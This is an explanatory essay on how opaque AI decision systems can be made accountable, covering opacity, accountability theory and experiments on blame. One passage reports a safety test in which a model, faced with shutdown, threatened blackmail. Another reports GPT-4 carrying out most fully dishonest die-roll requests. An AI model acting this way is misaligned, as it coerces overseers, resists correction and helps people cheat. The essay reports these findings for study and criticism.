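# Which Explanations Make Opaque AI Systems Accountable and Controllable

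## What makes a system opaque, and what would make it answerable?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot see or do not understand. Lenders, insurers, employers and public agencies use such machine-learning systems to score applicants, rank candidates and flag claims. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, the developer is the one that built it, often a different company, and the decision subject is the person the system scores. Many researchers in computer science, law and public administration have studied what would make deployers and developers answer for the results. Their proposals range from software that explains a single decision to court orders that make a company hand over its files.

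### Written rules and learned models

Computers made decisions about people long before machine learning. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes three kinds of automation. In the first and oldest, people set a rule through an ordinary policy process and programmers translate it into software, as when an agency codes its conditions for a benefit. The second uses machine learning to copy judgements that people used to make informally, such as graders' marks on essays. In the third, a program searches past records for patterns that predict some outcome, without an existing rule or judgement to copy, and the organisation bases its decisions on the predictions.

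Lending shows the difference. Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score

s = 0.04 × income + 0.5 × years in job − 0.1 × debt

with money in thousands, and approves the loan if s is at least 3. An applicant with an income of 40, two years in the job and a debt of 10 scores 1.6 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 1.6, and the lender refuses. A credit committee could have written those three weights down after a meeting. Equally, a program could have found them by going through the records of past borrowers and adjusting the numbers until the scores separated, as well as they could, the people who repaid from the people who did not.

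The two formulas would look the same on paper, but they would differ in why each thousand of debt subtracts 0.1. If a committee chose the figure, its members can give their reasons. If a program found it, the figure depends on which borrowers the lender happened to have, what the lender recorded about them and what outcome it told the program to predict. People made those choices too, but they influenced the figure only indirectly.

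This model is interpretable because it has only three weights, so a person can follow the whole calculation. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has billions of weights. An engineer with access can print them all and still not know what most of them contribute to an answer.

Software can do damage without machine learning, though. Over about twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on evidence from flawed software. In a system that assessed sick people for state-provided care, an assessor entered "none" under foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated. The textbook chapter presents both cases as failures of hand-written rules.

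### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

Whether a system is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. A lending formula may be clear to the programmer but not to the applicant. In 2016, the researcher Jenna Burrell divided the causes of opacity into secrecy, lack of technical training, and complexity. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, 2026) keeps that division and matches each cause to its own remedy.

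Some systems are opaque because of secrecy, as when a lender knows its formula but won't disclose it. The remedy is to give someone the authority to ask whether the reason for withholding it holds up. Deployers tend to give two reasons. The first is that applicants who knew the criteria would manipulate them. Cofone points out that this worry applies only if people can change the criterion, can do so easily, and are no better as candidates afterward. An applicant who pays off debt to raise a score has become a safer borrower, which is what the lender wanted. Applicants could also lie on the form, but the lender has to check for that whether or not it publishes the formula. The second reason is trade secrecy. It has some force for consumer products in a competitive market, but much less where public money pays for the system or where the request is only for error rates, which reveal no code.

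Cofone's main example is nH Predict, a tool that the American health insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay. The news outlet STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the prediction. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it began using the tool. According to the lawsuit against the company, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in five hundred appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't infer from the success rate how many of the refusals that weren't appealed were wrong. Still, the company had both figures and could have published them without revealing anything about the model's design. It fought disclosure for years, until a federal court in Minnesota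 ordered it in March 2026 to hand over policies, training materials and information about how its internal AI review board works.

One case is not enough to support the word "usually" in Cofone's title. It does show that a deployer can blame a system's opacity on complexity, or let others assume that complexity is the cause, when the missing information is two percentages.

Opacity that comes from a lack of training needs a different remedy. If the lender publishes its formula but neither the applicant nor the applicant's lawyer can understand it, they need an expert to interpret it for them, and publishing more will not help. The deployer can have the same problem when the manager who is supposed to oversee a system cannot judge what the vendor says and so defers to the vendor.

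When a system is opaque because of its complexity, nobody has the knowledge in a usable form, so a court order cannot obtain it. The engineers who built a large neural network often cannot say why a particular input led to a particular output. They can describe the data they used, the error rates and the tests they ran. Cofone fairly points out that "partial explanation isn't no explanation", though an overall error rate may not satisfy an applicant who was refused. Much of the technical research on explanation tries to go further and recover a reason for the individual output.

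The remedies cannot replace one another. Research on how neural networks work internally does not help an applicant whose lender is keeping a model with only three weights secret. A disclosure order can leave a layperson with more files than they can make sense of. Many real systems are secret, technical and complex at once, so removing one obstacle to understanding them exposes the next.

### Accountability as a relation

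Removing opacity would let people see a system, but it wouldn't settle whether anyone has to answer for it. Most of the literature on that question takes its terms from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens's study of whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable. Bovens found the word "accountability" used so loosely that he compared it to a dustbin of good intentions, and he narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional tribunal or even a journalist.

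On this definition, account-giving has three stages: information, questioning and consequences. The lender tells a financial regulator how it scores applicants. The regulator asks why years in a job weigh so heavily. If it finds the answer inadequate, it can fine the lender or forbid the practice. Some scholars would accept reporting and debate alone, but Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, even if the forum never imposes them, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen can obtain redress but cannot punish anyone, and audit offices often depend on a parliament to act on their findings.

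Explaining a decision is different from justifying it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The coach can fully explain every selection and apply the criterion consistently, but has no justification for any of them. A lender could likewise use a formula that everybody understands but that has no justification.

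Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, extended the definition to software by using Bovens's framework to review 242 articles from 2008 to 2018. The resulting definition describes a "networked account" in which developers, decision makers and users each have to explain and justify their own part, at every stage of the system's life, to forums inside and outside the organisation. A forum may ask about one component or the whole system. Poechhacker and Kacianka (2021) quote the definition in full in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context*.

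The network is needed because responsibility in large organisations passes through many hands, a problem Bovens had already described for government departments. Poechhacker and Kacianka illustrate it with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misdetected her, the safety driver was distracted, and the chassis manufacturer's emergency brake was disabled because it interfered with autonomous driving. They draw three causal diagrams of the car. The driver is among those who must answer if the diagram lets the driver take over directly, but not if it gives the driver no causal influence on the car's path. All three diagrams are mathematically sound, so the choice between them can't be made on mathematical grounds.

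In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) still base their definition of accountability on Bovens. They note, however, that developers update large language models after release and deployers change the instructions and documents fed into them, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running the following week.

Lindberg's rival to Bovens's definition, cited by Poechhacker and Kacianka, makes the forum a principal, roughly an employer or voter who has delegated a task and may demand a report on it. That definition fits staff and elected officials well but fits the refused applicant badly, because the applicant never delegated anything to the lender. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) gives a parallel from world politics, in which the World Bank answers thoroughly to the governments that authorise it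 and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Bovens's definition leaves room for courts and ombudsmen who are not principals but can take up the applicant's case.

### What accountability is not

Transparency supplies the first stage of accountability but may not lead to the others. A lender that posts its formula online is transparent, but it is not accountable if nobody can question it and it faces no consequences for a bad answer. Kemper and Kolkman conclude in *Transparent to whom* (2018) that no one can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience.

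Responsibility concerns who brought something about and deserves praise or blame. Lechterman reports that some philosophers treat responsibility as a precondition of accountability, but that Helen Nissenbaum does not. In her view, a person can owe an account for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did. This view suits automated decisions better, since a lender should have to answer for a bad score even when no employee was to blame.

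In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) distinguish the accountable party, who steps forward to answer for a harm, from the liable party, who compensates the victim. Under strict liability, a company pays without proof of fault. Cooper and colleagues favour this where the involvement of many people makes blame hard to assign, because it moves the cost of bad luck from victims to those best placed to prevent harm. A victim may then receive money without ever learning what happened.

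Control is the ability to change what a system does in an intended direction. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several. Orders, budgets and laws also steer conduct, and they do so in advance, without requiring anyone to explain it to a forum.

Lechterman argues that even a working accountability relation is limited, because it mainly checks conduct against standards and cannot determine what those standards should be. If a society has not decided whether lenders may consider an applicant's years in a job, a forum can establish that this lender does so but has little basis for judging the practice. Lechterman still thinks holding lenders to account is worthwhile, because it can expose conduct that everyone agrees is grossly wrong and gives lawmakers material for better rules.

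### The forms of account and two tests

People who want to make opaque systems answerable can choose from a range of tools. Some are accounts in the strict sense, and others, such as user controls, are alternatives to accounts meant for the same purpose.

| Form | Who gives it | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution: each input's share of the credit for one output | Deployer, using separate software | Decision subject, or staff who use the system |
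| Counterfactual explanation: which changes to the inputs would have produced a different output | Deployer | Decision subject |
| Interpretable model: the whole calculation, in a form a person can follow | Developer or deployer | Anyone with access to it |
| Mechanistic interpretability: how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour | Researchers, often at the developer | Developer and outside experts |
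| Stated reasons: text that a language model generates about its own answer | Developer, through the product | User |
| User controls: settings, instructions and corrections | Developer or deployer | User |
| Audit: a structured examination against a stated standard | Internal or outside auditors | Deployer, regulator or public |
| Justification: reasons why the decision system is acceptable | Deployer | Court, regulator or public |
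| Reviewable records: documents and logs of how people built and used the system | Developer and deployer | Auditor, regulator or court |
| Formal inquiry: answers under questioning, with consequences in view | Developer and deployer | Court, regulator or parliament |

Two questions apply to every row. The first is whether the form of explanation helps a forum hold someone to account. To do so, it must serve at least one of Bovens's stages by giving the forum information it lacked, a question the actor cannot dismiss, or grounds for imposing a consequence. The second is whether it helps a person change the outcome, either a user who wants the system to behave differently or a decision subject who wants a different decision.

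A form can pass one test and fail the other. An applicant who finds out how to raise the score to 3 and does so gets the loan without anyone at the lender defending the formula. A regulator holds the lender to account when it makes the lender justify the weight on years in a job, rejects the answer and removes the weight. But the same applicant's score then falls from 1.6 to 0.6, which leaves the applicant further from getting the loan if the threshold stays at 3.

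## Does the black-box label change who gets blamed?

A lender that cannot or will not say why it refused an applicant may call its model a black box. Critics of the phrase think it works as an excuse, because it suggests that nobody chose the outcome or could have prevented it. Others use it to warn about machines that their own makers do not understand. Psychologists can test how listeners interpret the phrase, and they have run experiments on several closely related questions.

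### From a sealed box to a complaint

The phrase "black box" seems to date from the Second World War. British physicists had developed a new magnetron, a component that made much more powerful radar possible, and sent it to the United States via Canada in a sealed black metal box to keep it secret. *Looking inside the black box* (Attar, Buresch and colleagues, 2025) takes this account from Philipp von Hilgers and follows the phrase into cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. There the black box became a method in which researchers recorded what went in and what came out, and ignored the mechanism. Behaviourist psychologists treated people the same way when they studied only stimulus and response. Programmers still do this with software, such as when they use a function that calculates square roots and need to know what it returns but not how it works.

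None of these uses implied criticism. The aircraft flight recorder, also called a black box, even has a good reputation because its data help investigators explain crashes.

To find out what the phrase means now, Attar and colleagues searched German-language journalism from 2020 to 2022. They found 5,264 articles and randomly selected eight from each month, for a sample of 288 articles from 126 publications. They distinguished four uses of "black box". The first is technical and refers to a flight recorder or the data processing inside an AI system. The second refers to anything people do not understand, the third to something that somebody obscures on purpose, and the fourth to something that somebody obscures with intent to harm. One newspaper used the fourth sense when it wrote that clerical rulers had turned their country into a black box by cutting off the internet for six days.

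Uses of the term "black box" differ in whether anyone is at fault. Nobody is to blame for puberty, which one article called a black box, but somebody did cut off the internet in another case. When a journalist calls a lender's model a black box, readers could think that nobody can understand the model or that the lender refuses to explain it.

Attar and colleagues found a negative tone in 33 of the 43 passages about AI. The most common complaint was that nobody could trace how a system reached its result, and the journalists seldom suggested that people had lost control of it. The researchers settled their classifications by discussion, did not measure how often separate coders agreed, and do not consider the sample representative. They also studied what journalists wrote, which may differ from what readers concluded about responsibility.

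### Real ignorance and chosen secrecy

Some of the people who build the largest models say they do not understand them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025; excerpted in Reece, 2025), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and hopes for an instrument like an MRI scanner that would show what happens inside a model. The fear is that training could unintentionally produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, and that developers who cannot look inside would struggle to notice.

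Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, objects that the AI industry uses this real gap in knowledge to confuse people about things it does know. The main example is a safety test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 play an assistant at a fictional company. The model received emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and hinting that the engineer was having an affair. In 84% of cases, it produced text that threatened blackmail. When the news site Axios reported this, it reminded readers that the inner workings of such models are a black box. But the testers had written the emails and had left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown. Readers who think only about the model's unknown inner workings may overlook the testers' part in the result.

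Salvaggio then lists what companies could publish without understanding the network: the training data, the criteria for selecting it, the standing instructions a model receives before any user types, and the changes software makes to a user's text. For example, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok got its distinctive character largely from one line of plain English in its instructions, which told it to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary.

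Cofone raises a similar objection about systems that make decisions about people. In Cofone's view, the black-box framing makes opacity seem inevitable in complex technology, even in cases such as nH Predict, where the deployer already had the missing figures.

Campolo and Crawford (2020) made an earlier version of this criticism in *Enchanted Determinism*. They describe a way of talking about deep learning, the training of large neural networks, that pairs claims of "superhuman" accuracy with an inability to explain the results. They think this gives the makers what their subtitle calls "Power without Responsibility". *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) likewise argues that hype lets makers claim they have built something very powerful but have no responsibility for it or control over it. In *Smoke & Mirrors*, Thomasen and Kellen (2025) extend the criticism to law by connecting talk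 of magic with attempts to avoid legal as well as moral responsibility.

Much of this is compatible with Amodei's warning. Salvaggio says that Amodei is "speaking accurately" about the connections inside a network, and Cofone accepts that some opacity is technical. In the warning, Amodei does not deny that companies choose their data and decide what to publish. Anthropic may be able to identify exactly who wrote the test even if it cannot explain why the network produced a particular threat.

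Amodei and Salvaggio disagree about where the danger lies. Amodei worries about future models that nobody can inspect, while Salvaggio thinks such fears draw attention away from people whom existing systems already harm. Salvaggio also plays down the gap in knowledge by saying that models just continue text according to statistical patterns. But Amodei is describing a developer's inability to predict which prompts will produce a threat, and Salvaggio's explanation doesn't help with that. Amodei calls the technology's progress "inexorable", which is close to the language of fate that the critics object to, although he adds that people can change how it happens.

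The critics' remaining claim is that the label helps companies escape blame. This doesn't follow from their other claims. Ignorance could equally count against a company, since it chose to sell a product it doesn't understand. To test the claim directly, a researcher could give two groups the same accident report and call the system a black box in only one group's copy. The relevant experiments vary the grammar of a sentence, how much the machine decides, how people instruct it, or whether it gives explanations, but none varies whether the system is called a black box.

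### How the story is told

Wording can shift blame between people. In an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, readers blamed a woman more for a fire, and held her liable for more money, when they read that she toppled a candle than when they read that the candle toppled. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) applies the idea to software. 122 students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a program that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The other version opened with the company that created the program and said that the recommendation "was generated by" it. The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

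The average responsibility ratings barely differed. The AI scored 49.9 when the story made it the actor and 49.1 when it did not. The company scored 72.1 and 69.3 respectively, so the students held it slightly more responsible when the AI was the actor, the opposite of what the researchers expected. An effect appeared only when the researchers accounted for experience with AI. Students who knew little about AI gave it more responsibility when the text made it the actor, and experienced students did not (p = 0.032). The same kind of analysis suggested that this wording reduced the company's responsibility, although the company's average rating was higher with it.

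The researchers note that many students answered 0, 50 or 100, so averages summarise their answers poorly. The result also depends on an interaction in one student sample, which makes it weak evidence that wording protects companies. Across both versions, students rated the company most responsible, at 71, against 49 for the AI and 42 for the patients.

The machine's actions in a story affect blame far more than the grammar does. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one, about 160 people from Britain and the United States each read one of three versions of the story and rated blame from 0 to 100.

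| What happens in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Most of the blame moved to the AI once it chose the method. Letting it also choose the goal made no further difference. The AI was still blamed less than a person would have been. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack, the human's blame score was about 94.

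Another of their experiments added a developer to the scenario. In one version, the developer knew from its tests that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it never ran the tests. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause of the losses and rated it about equally in both versions, with no obvious leniency for skipping the tests. However, the versions also differed in what the user had asked for, so they do not isolate the effect of the developer's ignorance. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user and left those for the AI about the same.

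The last experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of how an AI is described. Carro and Lagnado split the AI into two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 49.7 to 28.2, although the user had done nothing different. Participants rated each party on its own scale, so a high score for one did not force a lower score for another. A company that describes an accident as the work of many interacting components might benefit in the same way, but the experiment showed this effect only for users.

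### The person beside the machine

Blame can also fall on an employee who had little power to prevent the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails and so protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The safety driver in Uber's Arizona crash is an obvious candidate, and so is a loan officer who has to sign off on a model's refusals.

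Experiments suggest that people blame a human more for a team's mistake when the human's teammate is an AI than when it is another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in all. Each participant considered a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without being told which member had caused it. Participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI.

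This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although people in that position usually try to shift blame. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy, because participants saw the AI as working within limits that others had set and the human as free to question or override it. All four studies used bank lending, and the researchers did not preregister them.

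The bank-hacking experiments seem to suggest the opposite, since participants put most of the blame on the AI whenever it chose the crime. This may be because it was clear in those stories who made the harmful choice, but unclear in the lending stories. It is usually unclear with a black box too, so if the black-box label shifts blame at all, it could shift it towards the loan officer rather than the machine. This is a guess from two sets of experiments, neither of which used the label.

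### Instructions that leave the method open

People also judge themselves, and a machine can make it easier for them to do something they would rather not admit to. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) reported 13 experiments on what people ask a machine to do for them. In the first two, with 597 and 801 participants, each person privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest.

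Others handed the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. Some wrote a rule stating which number to report for each roll, and about 75% of them chose honest reporting. Among people who picked a set of example reports to train the machine on, about half stayed honest. The rest only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and 12 to 16% of them were honest.

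Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that people find it morally harder to spell out a dishonest act. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine, which the researchers call a "black-box unethical strategy". But when they showed the sets of training examples to a separate group, the most common prediction of what the machine would do with each set was correct. Participants could therefore steer the result quite well without having to state that they wanted to cheat.

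The effect comes more from vague instructions than from machines themselves. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, the researchers found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked human helpers to. But *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, reports that human helpers carried out 42% of the fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, while the language model GPT-4 carried out 93%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may refuse more or less often.

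These experiments measured what people were willing to request, and no participant had to answer to a forum. They still suggest that an investigator who searches only for an explicit order may find nothing, because a manager who tells a system to cut costs may get a result that the manager would never have written down as a rule.

### When the system explains itself

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision, can misdirect blame, even though explanations might be expected to help people trace a decision to whoever designed the system. They start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to respond to the reasons behind that person's conduct. A system that gives a reason for refusing a loan seems to have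 reasons of its own, so people may blame the system and forget its developer.

Lima and colleagues see a similar risk for decision subjects. If a lender says an application failed for lack of collateral, the applicant appears to have had some control over the result, even if they had no way of getting any. Developers choose which explanations people see, so they could encourage either impression on purpose. Lima and colleagues recommend interpretable models and binding regulation to keep responsibility with developers.

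Three of the four researchers then tested part of this argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), running three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, a company's AI system rejected a job applicant named Taylor. The system either gave no reason, cited a lack of experience, or said it had rejected Taylor because she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company deserved.

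Participants who saw the explanation about experience blamed the AI, the developer and the company about as much as when the system gave no reason. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the AI. The other two studies were about a hospital AI system that wrongly gave an emergency patient low priority, and the results were largely the same. How much people blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought software could deserve blame. The analysis explained about 44% of the variation in blame for the AI when it included participants' stated views on this and on the roles of the people involved, and about 3% when it left those views out.

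So explanations did not turn the machine into a scapegoat, contrary to the concern raised in the 2022 argument. The concern about decision subjects remains open, because participants did not rate Taylor's own share of the blame. The explanation that did direct blame at people revealed an unacceptable reason, and Lima and colleagues point out that an organisation that wants to avoid prosecution would not offer it.

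In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) at first seemed to find that explanations reduce blame for AI. They had 410 people use an app to help sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and inedible. About half saw only the app's verdict. The others also saw example images and the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the verdict. All then imagined that they had trusted the app and poisoned a friend. On a scale from 1 to 7, blame for the AI averaged 4.15 without explanations and 3.72 with them. Self-blame did not differ significantly.

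A second study, with 501 people, did not reproduce the effect. It tested three kinds of explanation separately, and blame for the AI averaged 4.53, 4.62 and 4.60, against 4.72 for the group without explanations. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The first study had combined two kinds of explanation, so the second was not an exact repeat. Together with the results on Taylor and the hospital, the second study suggests that explanations have little effect, if any, on how much people blame a machine.

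The mushroom research also gives reason to doubt that blaming the AI takes blame away from its developers. In the second study, people who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more, with a correlation of 0.63. How much people blamed the AI was unrelated to how much they blamed themselves, whereas Mara and colleagues would have expected a relationship if participants had been using the app as a scapegoat.

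### The human decider as a black box

Calling an algorithm a black box implies that the judge or loan officer it replaces is easier to understand. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested whether people understand human decision-makers better. One group rated how well they understood the way a judge assesses whether a defendant will reoffend, and another group did the same for an algorithm. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judge averaged 5.35 and the algorithm 3.96. Two further groups described the process in detail before rating their understanding, and their averages were 3.22 for the judge and 3.03 for the algorithm. Most of the judge's advantage therefore disappeared once people tried to explain the process.

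Recruiters and radiologists showed the same pattern, though some of the gap remained for them. Bonezzi and colleagues think people assume a judge reasons as they would, and assume this less readily about an algorithm. In a later experiment they told some participants that ordinary people are very bad at estimating the risk of reoffending. Those participants no longer overestimated their understanding of the judge more than that of the algorithm.

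A deployer could therefore fairly reply that applicants lose less insight than critics suppose when a model replaces a loan officer. But that reply addresses only understanding. A regulator can question a loan officer, check the answers against the files and penalise the officer for bad ones. When a model makes the decision, the regulator has to question the people who built the model and chose to use it.

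## Does accountability require understanding the model?

The people who built a model and those who chose to use it may tell a regulator that they could not have known what it would do. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this can be a valid defence when the machine learns. If he is right, the regulator could question everyone involved and still find nobody to hold responsible.

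### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee how it will behave. He also argued that neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully control or predict it, because its behaviour depends on what it learns from data. He concluded that nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines do, a problem he called the responsibility gap. He thought society would have to accept this gap or give up the machines.

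The argument also assumes that the machine cannot take responsibility itself, which few people dispute. *No One to Blame* (2026), which quotes AI practitioners, calls it "conceptually incomplete" to hold a software agent accountable when it cannot understand or experience the consequences. The paper also describes companies widening the gap, for example through disclaimers and terms of service that pass responsibility to users.

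The premise about foresight does not specify what a person has to foresee. A lender cannot know in advance which applicants its model will wrongly refuse, but it can estimate how often this will happen by testing the model on past borrowers. If the model would have refused 4 in 100 of those who repaid, the lender can expect errors at roughly that rate, and if it uses the model, it has chosen to accept them. Matthias's defence would cover only the kinds of harm that no reasonable test would have revealed. The defence is more plausible for a machine that keeps learning after release, because the earlier tests may no longer apply. Even then, somebody decided to let the machine keep learning and decided how closely to monitor it.

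*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) disputes the premise about control, arguing that human intention shapes every layer of a machine-learning system. The only exception would be a machine able to rewrite all its own objectives independently of any human purpose. This is true of the systems people use now, but it doesn't show that people intend everything those systems do. A lender that tells a program to predict repayment does not necessarily intend to refuse everyone who recently changed jobs. The forum still has to find out what each person could have prevented.

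Kroll (2018) gives a fuller reply in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, arguing that no system is wholly inscrutable because people can understand it without following its mechanism. They can study what its designers wanted it to do and why they built it the way they did, as well as its inputs, outputs and effects. A regulator could ask the lender which past borrowers its model learned from, what error rate it considered acceptable and how refusals fell across different groups, and the lender could answer without interpreting any of the model's weights.

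In one of Kroll's examples, a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers are more likely to repay because they tend to have higher incomes. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could easily dress up. Kroll thinks a proper review would reject the model no matter how strong the correlation is.

On this view, a deployer that calls the effects of its system unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". Doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, but we still punish those who fall below a professional standard. Kroll would call it malpractice to apply a learning method to data without asking what the results should capture, and considers the resulting opacity a choice.

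Kroll's 2018 argument works best for a system with one purpose, such as a lending model, because reviewers can ask whether it is fit for that purpose. A company that sells a general chatbot offers it for almost any use and can test only a small fraction of what users will ask. Kroll's argument therefore applies more easily to the chatbot's deployer than to its seller. A lender that uses the chatbot to assess applicants must have had some reason to think it could do that job, and a regulator can ask for that reason.

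That still leaves cases where the developer tested thoroughly, the lender monitored carefully, and neither had reason to expect the harm that occurred. Perhaps nobody is to blame in those cases. But this responsibility gap is much smaller than the one Matthias described, and it isn't unique to learning machines. A bridge can also collapse under a stress that competent engineers had no reason to expect.

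### Who is to blame and who must pay

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes who is to blame for a harm from who must compensate for it. It argues that the two questions require different information and that neither answer follows from the other. The victim of an accident may be entitled to compensation even if no one is to blame.

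Suppose an applicant to the lender with the three-weight formula has an income of 50, four years in the job and a debt of 5. The score is 2.0 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5, above the threshold of 3. But a credit agency has mixed up two people's files and reports a debt of 15. The score falls to 2.5, the lender refuses the loan, and the applicant loses a deposit of 5,000 on a house.

To decide compensation, a court needs to know whether the error caused the loss, how large the loss was and who is legally liable for it. It can test whether the error changed the model's output by running the application again with the correct debt. This would work equally well for a model with billions of weights, if the lender had kept the version it used. Under strict liability, the court would not have to ask whether anyone was careless.

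Blame depends on what people knew and could have done. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, asked participants to consider whether each party contributed to the harm, did so intentionally, should have prevented it, and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. The credit agency clearly contributed, but not intentionally. Whether it should have caught the error depends on its procedures and on any earlier complaints. The lender could perhaps have let the applicant check the data before it decided. The evidence on these questions is in contracts, emails and complaint logs, and the model's weights would add nothing to it.

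The two answers can therefore differ. A lender might have to pay without being at fault. An agency that ignored ten warnings about mixed-up files would deserve blame even if, by luck, no applicant had lost money. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* similarly distinguishes everyday praise and blame from the rules institutions use to reward or punish conduct. So accountability is still possible even if Matthias is right about moral responsibility.

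Opacity causes more trouble when all the inputs are correct. Suppose a neural network refuses a loan to an applicant whose data are accurate, and nobody can say why. Running it again gives the same answer. Since lenders do not owe everyone a loan, the court first has to decide whether the refusal was wrong. It may have been wrong if the network inferred the applicant's religion from an address, and acceptable if the network detected a real sign of risk. Investigators can vary the inputs and compare groups of applicants, but they may never establish whether this particular refusal was wrong.

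### Do critics hold machines to a higher standard?

Defenders of opaque models often reply that human decision-makers are opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues made this argument in 2019, suggesting that critics expect algorithms to be more transparent than any judge or doctor can be. The experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues, in which people overestimated how well they understood human decision-makers, give the argument some support.

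Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reports Alex London's medical version of the argument. Doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. London therefore thinks that, where doctors do not know the underlying causes, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one can harm patients by leaving diseases undiagnosed. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of paracetamol, which people trust because of clinical trials and drug regulators, although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain.

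Buijsman discusses two defenders, Durán and Jongsma, who require not only a good test score but also that experts have reason to consider the system's evidence relevant. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this second requirement even if it scored well on a technical test.

Buijsman's main reply is that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions, because in high-risk settings a person usually decides. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then could revise their answers after seeing those of a system that was right 86% of the time. They got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% without the system, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. People can therefore fail to benefit from an accurate system, but the experiment does not show that explanations would have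 helped. Buijsman also concedes that the explanations now available typically fall short of what their supporters want from them.

Another reply concerns the power these systems give their owners. Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* discusses COMPAS, a secret commercial algorithm that informs decisions in the United States about whom to detain before trial. The chief executive of the company that owns it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Before such systems, no individual could do that without going through legislatures or courts. If one model replaces hundreds of separate judgements, it seems reasonable to ask more of its owner than of any one judge.

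Pamuk adds in *Beyond Transparency* that people can argue their case in person with a human official, and that automation removes this protection. A deployer could restore some of it by employing staff to hear appeals, but those staff would need the authority and information to reach a different decision.

The double-standard argument is convincing against demands for a complete account of the model's mechanism, since no human could fully explain their own thinking. It is much weaker against demands that people already make of each other. Judges cannot report everything that happened in their heads, but they have to write down reasons that a higher court can review.

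### Explanation or justification

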